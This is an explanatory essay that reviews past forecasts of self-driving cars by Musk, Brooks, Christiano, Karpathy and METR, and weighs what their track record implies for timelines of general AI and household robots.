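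| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020; 811 authorised for driverless use in Texas in October 2026 |
| January 2025 | Paid, unsupervised service in Austin in June 2025 | Opened that month, with a monitor in each car |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | "Dozens of major cities" by the end of 2026 | Eight metropolitan areas by mid-November |

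The first promise took about ten years to meet instead of two, and the service that opened covered only part of one city. Between 2019 and 2024, Musk said almost every year that full autonomy would arrive that year or the next. We can learn very little about progress from a forecast date that stays a year away whatever happens. Fortune (2024) reports that when Chris Anderson, the head of TED, raised the missed dates in April 2022, Musk brushed off the question and replied that he was not always right.

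These promises are poor evidence of what informed people believed. Musk was selling cars, and in 2024 Tesla's lawyers persuaded a judge that his statements about self-driving were "corporate puffery".

He was one of many, though. Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions by major executives, most from around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none had come true. The chart isn't a random sample of opinion, since executives with cautious expectations had less reason to announce them.

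Waymo has done better. It promised to open in five more cities in 2026 and had done so by February. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) also said the company was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. In October it reported more than 500,000 a week.

### Brooks's own predictions

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given date. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) updated the list in the summer and scored several predictions early.

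| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within their area of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered roughly this in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 major cities |
| A deployed robot that carries a package from a van to inside the front door | 2028 | Brooks has seen no plausible demonstration |
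| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Brooks has seen no reliable demonstration of even one |

San Francisco is Brooks's clearest miss, by about eight years. He argues that it only partly counts because people help the cars remotely, which he writes is believed to happen every few miles. Waymo's staffing makes that rate doubtful. At the fleet's mileage in early 2026, a request every three miles would mean an average of about 127 requests a minute around the clock. At half a minute each, the agents on duty could answer only about 140 a minute, leaving almost no spare capacity for busy hours.

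"No earlier than" predictions are also easy to get right. Someone who predicted "not before 2100" for everything would make no errors until one of the predicted events happened. Brooks took more of a risk when he also gave a latest date. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now thinks that prediction is in serious danger of being wrong. By his own account, he has been slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought he was a pessimist.

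He will probably be right that Waymo won't reach 50 cities by the end of 2027, but by a smaller margin than he expected. He argued that Waymo would have ten cities at the end of 2026 and could not multiply that by five in a year. It had 15 in October, so it would have to more than triple that number to reach 50. In February the company said it was preparing for service in more than 20.

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would decide whether self-driving succeeds in the US and that no other company mattered. This newer prediction already looks weaker, because Tesla has since driven more than three million driverless miles.

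### Bets at even odds

In early 2016, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, bet at even odds that the public would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten US cities by July 2023. He put the probability at 60%, and he made about a dozen such bets because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed. He lost, because only Phoenix clearly met the standard when the bets came due.

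Christiano gave a new forecast that month when asked. His median was two and a half years, or about January 2026, for self-driving cars to reach ten of the 50 largest US cities. Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026, though four were initially open only to invited riders. So his first forecast was more than two and a half years too early, and his second was off by weeks or months, depending on whether invite-only service counts.

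A lost bet at these odds is weak evidence. Suppose someone gave equal credence to a forecaster who said 60% and another who said 30%, and the event didn't happen. That outcome was 1.75 times as likely on the second view (0.7 divided by 0.4), which raises the second forecaster's credibility only from 50% to 64%. Losing a dozen bets on the same event is no more evidence than losing one. In hindsight, Christiano thought 30% to 40% would have been reasonable in 2016, and 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

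His account also contradicts the common story that the whole field was wildly optimistic. Most of the people he consulted thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. The sample was small and informal, but the people in it had less reason than executives to exaggerate.

Forecasts of very fast AI progress have also been wrong about self-driving cars. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once guessed, very tentatively, that AI would kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, but Waymo now sells rides in them.

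Other bets depend on how their terms are defined. National Review describes one between the journalists Tim Lee and Ryan Avent over whether self-driving cars would become widely available to people without driving licences. Lee doubted that consumers would get them before the 2030s. Today someone without a licence can hail a driverless taxi in parts of 15 cities, but nobody can buy a car that does the same job, so either man could claim to be ahead.

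### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described the long gap between demonstration and product as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Patel. Reaching 90% reliability is the first nine, 99% the second, and 99.9% the third. Each nine cuts failures tenfold, and Karpathy claims that each takes about as much work as the one before.

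If a nine takes w years, a failure rate that starts at f₀ falls to

f(t) = f₀ × 10^(−t/w)

after t years. Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, which puts w between about 1.7 and 2.5 years.

A demonstration car that completes 90% of its ten-mile drives fails roughly once per 100 miles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about one police-reportable crash per 250,000 miles. Closing that gap takes 3.4 more nines of reliability, or six to eight years at Karpathy's pace. This fits his own experience. In about 2014, a friend gave him a faultless ride around Palo Alto in a Google car, and he thought the technology was very close.

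Karpathy says demonstrations no longer impress him, least of all those prepared for an audience. Tesla released such a demonstration in late 2016, a video of a car driving itself, with the message that the software only needed fine-tuning. According to Fortune, a lead engineer later told a court that the video had been doctored at Musk's request.

The rule of equal work per nine is based on impression rather than measurement, and there is reason to expect each nine to take more work than the last. Each nine makes failures ten times rarer, so a developer needs ten times as many miles to find the same number of them. Calendar time per nine can stay constant only if testing grows exponentially, as Waymo's has. Its total driverless miles rose from about 50 million by the end of 2024 to 271 million by mid-2026, a pace that would multiply the total tenfold in about two years. A company that could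 not expand its fleet or its simulations that fast would take longer to reach each successive nine.

### METR's comparison of driving with software

In July 2025, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which puts driving and office-type tasks on one scale. The scale is a system's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes half the time. Horizons for software, mathematics and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's driver assistance was doubling about every 20 months.

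The difference compounds over a few years. At Tesla's 0.6 doublings a year, a tenfold gain (about 3.32 doublings) takes 5.5 years. At one doubling every six months, it takes 20 months, and in 5.5 years the horizon would grow about 2,000-fold. METR's pace for Tesla is also two to three times slower than the one Karpathy remembered, though it covers a later period.

Slow growth of this kind is still exponential. Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* that Musk praised the "exponential improvement" in Tesla's software in January 2025. METR's estimate of about 52% a year is also exponential, but exponential growth can be fast or slow.

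METR used a different method for driving than for everything else. It took the average distance between disengagements, the moments when a driver takes over, and converted it into time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If failures come at random, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to 50% at t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car with one disengagement every ten hours therefore has a 50% time horizon of just under seven hours.

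The distances come from FSD Community Tracker, a website where Tesla owners volunteer data about their drives. It counts a disengagement as critical if the driver acted to avoid an accident, a missed red light or some other danger, and as non-critical for problems such as being in the wrong lane. Nobody checks those judgements, and METR notes that people may also use the software mainly where they know it works.

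Later data show that these figures are unreliable. Roth reports in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* that miles per critical disengagement seemed to rise about twentyfold with version 14.1 of Tesla's software, then fell nearly to the earlier level with version 14.2. On METR's trend, a twentyfold gain would take seven years. Tesla is unlikely to have made seven years of progress in one release and lost it in the next. A change in who was reporting, or what they reported, could produce the same pattern.

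METR's larger problem is that Tesla wasn't the leader. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead but couldn't include it because Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data. Even with those data, measuring miles between failures would leave out much of Waymo's progress. In February 2026, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, based on 127 million miles. The figure for 271 million miles is 93%. It barely changed while Waymo was opening in one city after another, so the company's progress was mostly in expanding where its cars can drive.

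### Two kinds of horizon

METR has not extended its regular measurements to driving, but it has updated its software figures. GPT-5, added in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the best models had reached 16 hours by then, the horizon had grown sevenfold in nine months, doubling roughly every three months.

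Whether driving is behind software on this scale depends on what counts as a failure. If a crash counts as a failure, a human driver who averages 30 mph and crashes once per 250,000 miles has a horizon of about 5,800 hours by METR's formula. At the same speed, Waymo's cars, with 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, have a horizon of about 18,000 hours. That is about a thousand times the 16-hour horizon for software, but it doesn't mean that AI drives a thousand times better than it writes software.

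METR's horizons for self-driving and software measure different things. METR explains that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, an eight-hour drive is thousands of short tasks, and a long driving horizon means that the driver rarely fails at any of them. A long software horizon means that a model can complete one complicated piece of work, even if it fails half the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon for software because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Its comparison is therefore between gains in reliability and gains in complexity, so slower growth in the driving horizon doesn't show that machines learn physical skills more slowly.

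### How long until Tesla matches the human crash rate?

We can still use METR's trend to estimate roughly when Tesla could reach one police-reportable crash per 250,000 miles, if we know what share of disengagements would have become crashes. In the volunteers' data for city streets, miles per critical disengagement peaked at 4,109 in October 2025 and later fell to 809. The table shows how long Tesla would take to reach that crash rate at 0.6 doublings a year.

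| Share of critical disengagements that would have become reportable crashes | Starting from 809 miles | Starting from 4,109 miles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14 years | 10 years |
| 1 in 10 | 8 years | 4 years |
| 1 in 100 | 3 years | Already there |

Nobody knows what share of driver interventions prevent a crash. It is surely below 100%, since many drivers take over before it is clear that anything would go wrong, and other road users often avoid a collision. Tesla could measure the share by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Without that measurement, the same trend is compatible with reaching human-level safety today or not until 2040.

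### Current forecasts

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, October 2026 | Owners can add their own cars to the robotaxi fleet | 2027 (Musk said 2026 in July 2025) |
| Levine, 2025 | Robots that can run a household | About 2030 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 |
| Brooks, 2018 | An affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | 2035 or later |
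| Goldberg, 2025 | Robot butlers and surgeons | After 2035 |
| Brooks, 2025 | Robots in use with hands close to human dexterity | After 2036 |

These are the views of a company and three roboticists who have built businesses in the field, so they aren't a survey of expert opinion. Levine disagrees with the other two mainly about robots. On driving, the remaining disagreement is largely about scale. Karpathy told Patel that self-driving is not nearly finished, because by "finished" he means that people no longer need a driving licence.

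Brooks repeated in the summer that home robots are behind schedule. He knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot handling the steps, clutter and narrow gaps in ordinary houses, and he dismissed many humanoid videos as staged on film sets. Figure's trial in 30 rented homes partly addresses that complaint, although it tested three chores, not whether the robot could get around a whole house.

Many forecasts of general AI no longer depend on progress in self-driving cars or robots, because they leave out physical work. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys expert predictions, polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). It asked them when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median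 forecast of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters, assuming this happens this century. Slow progress in robotics can't explain why these dates are so late, because the question leaves out mainly physical jobs.

### "Driving was late, so general AI will be late"

Brooks made the strictest form of this argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, in May 2019. He reasoned that an AI with all human abilities could drive, so it can't arrive before a machine that drives as people do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected driverless cars to spread over "the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded that general AI must take at least that long, and probably much longer.

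The logic holds if general AI has to include driving, but the date depends on what Urmson meant. A reader replied with a fuller quotation, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. On that reading, the longer period is the time needed to replace the world's cars, not to develop self-driving technology. Brooks answered that Urmson was talking about Level 5, which means driving anywhere in all conditions. Either way, the small deployments came on time, as Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in several cities by 2024.

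We also can't infer from a lower bound how much later general AI will arrive. If the last missing skill arrives in 2035, so does general AI, no matter when the other skills arrived. The knowledge that would let a car handle any road might also be what makes an AI general, in which case the two would arrive together.

A looser version of the argument, which doesn't rely on driving being part of general intelligence, is that forecasters were too optimistic about cars, so we should expect them to be too optimistic about AI. This deserves some weight, and Christiano says that watching things take surprisingly long has lengthened his own timelines. But it rests on one technology, and the optimists about cars were mostly executives. In 2023 Christiano gave a 30% chance of AI as economically important as cheap simulated experts by July 2033. The researchers he most respected thought that was too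 low, whereas people in self-driving had thought his odds on cars were too high, so the two groups' views shouldn't be discounted by the same amount.

### "Physical skill lags, so it says little about office work"

This reply to Brooks assumes that cars were late for reasons specific to the physical world, which is partly true. Patel pointed out that every extra robotaxi needs another car, while another copy of a language model needs only computing time. A driving model also has to be small enough to respond within a fraction of a second. Karpathy agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world.

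But the need for reliability caused much of the delay in self-driving cars. Most of the faults behind Waymo's recalls were in interpreting a scene or choosing an action, and office work also requires interpreting situations and choosing actions. Karpathy expects the same "march of nines" (from 90% reliability to 99%, then 99.9%) in serious software, where one mistake can expose the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. Patel suggested that modern AI already comes with the common sense that self-driving teams had to work hard to build. Karpathy was not convinced, because language models still have many gaps.

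Christiano responds that mistakes have worse consequences in driving than in most jobs. A driver makes a long series of quick judgements, such as how to get past a closed lane, with no time to check them first and no way to take them back, whereas a programmer can test code before anyone uses it. Checking can make the final results more reliable than the model itself. If a model gets one task in 100 wrong and tests catch 90% of the errors, only one wrong result in 1,000 gets through. A second, independent check that is just as good reduces that to one in 10,000.

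Office work also requires perception and movement. In METR's 2025 comparison, time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. In one set of failed attempts, more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place. Yet the computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as the others and were only about two years behind. That is a better sign for office automation than the driving record, because the lag did not come with slower growth.

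So the record of self-driving cars is a fair guide to AI timelines for work where mistakes do serious, immediate harm and are hard to catch, such as directing air traffic, but a poor one for work that someone can check and redo.

### "AI that speeds up research will soon close the physical gap"

If AI takes over much of AI research, progress in robotics could speed up as well, and today's lag would be a bad guide to the future. How much it speeds up depends on how much of the work is research. Suppose a tenfold improvement now takes T years, a share r of that time goes on research that AI can accelerate, and AI makes that part s times faster. The improvement then takes

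T × [(1 − r) + r/s]

years. With T at 5.5 years and research ten times faster, the result is about 3 years if research is half the work and about 1 year if it is 90%. In the first case, even infinitely fast research would leave 2.75 years.

Road testing may not be the bottleneck, at least for companies with large fleets. Measuring a rate of one crash per 250,000 miles to within 10% takes about 100 crashes, or 25 million miles. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in about six weeks. Tesla's driverless cars would take 11 months at their October rate of 75,000 miles a day. Better simulation could shorten both times.

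Home robots are harder to test because so few exist. If a robot has one serious failure in 10,000 chores, measuring that rate as precisely takes a million chores. A thousand robots doing ten chores a day would need 100 days, and each improved version would need another test. AI researchers could design better hands and simulators quickly, but someone would still have to build the hands and test them in homes.

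Brooks thinks forecasters go wrong by confusing the different speeds at which technologies are developed and deployed. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. That estimate is based on the pace of human researchers, so it isn't evidence that AI won't speed up research. His point about deployment is harder to answer. One maker of humanoid robots has forecast that they will be in 10% of American homes, about 13 million households, by 2030.

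Brooks cites SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, a rate he considers very high for a complex technology. At that rate, 10,000 home robots (an invented figure) would take 22 years to become 13 million. If the number doubled every year, it would take just over ten. AI might run factories well enough for the number to grow faster than either rate, but that would require robots that already work well in factories.

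The premise that faster research will close the gap *soon* is therefore the weakest part of this inference. It is more plausible for driving than for housework. Thousands of self-driving cars are already on the road, and a software update can improve all of them overnight, whereas the robots, hands and most of the data needed for housework don't exist yet.
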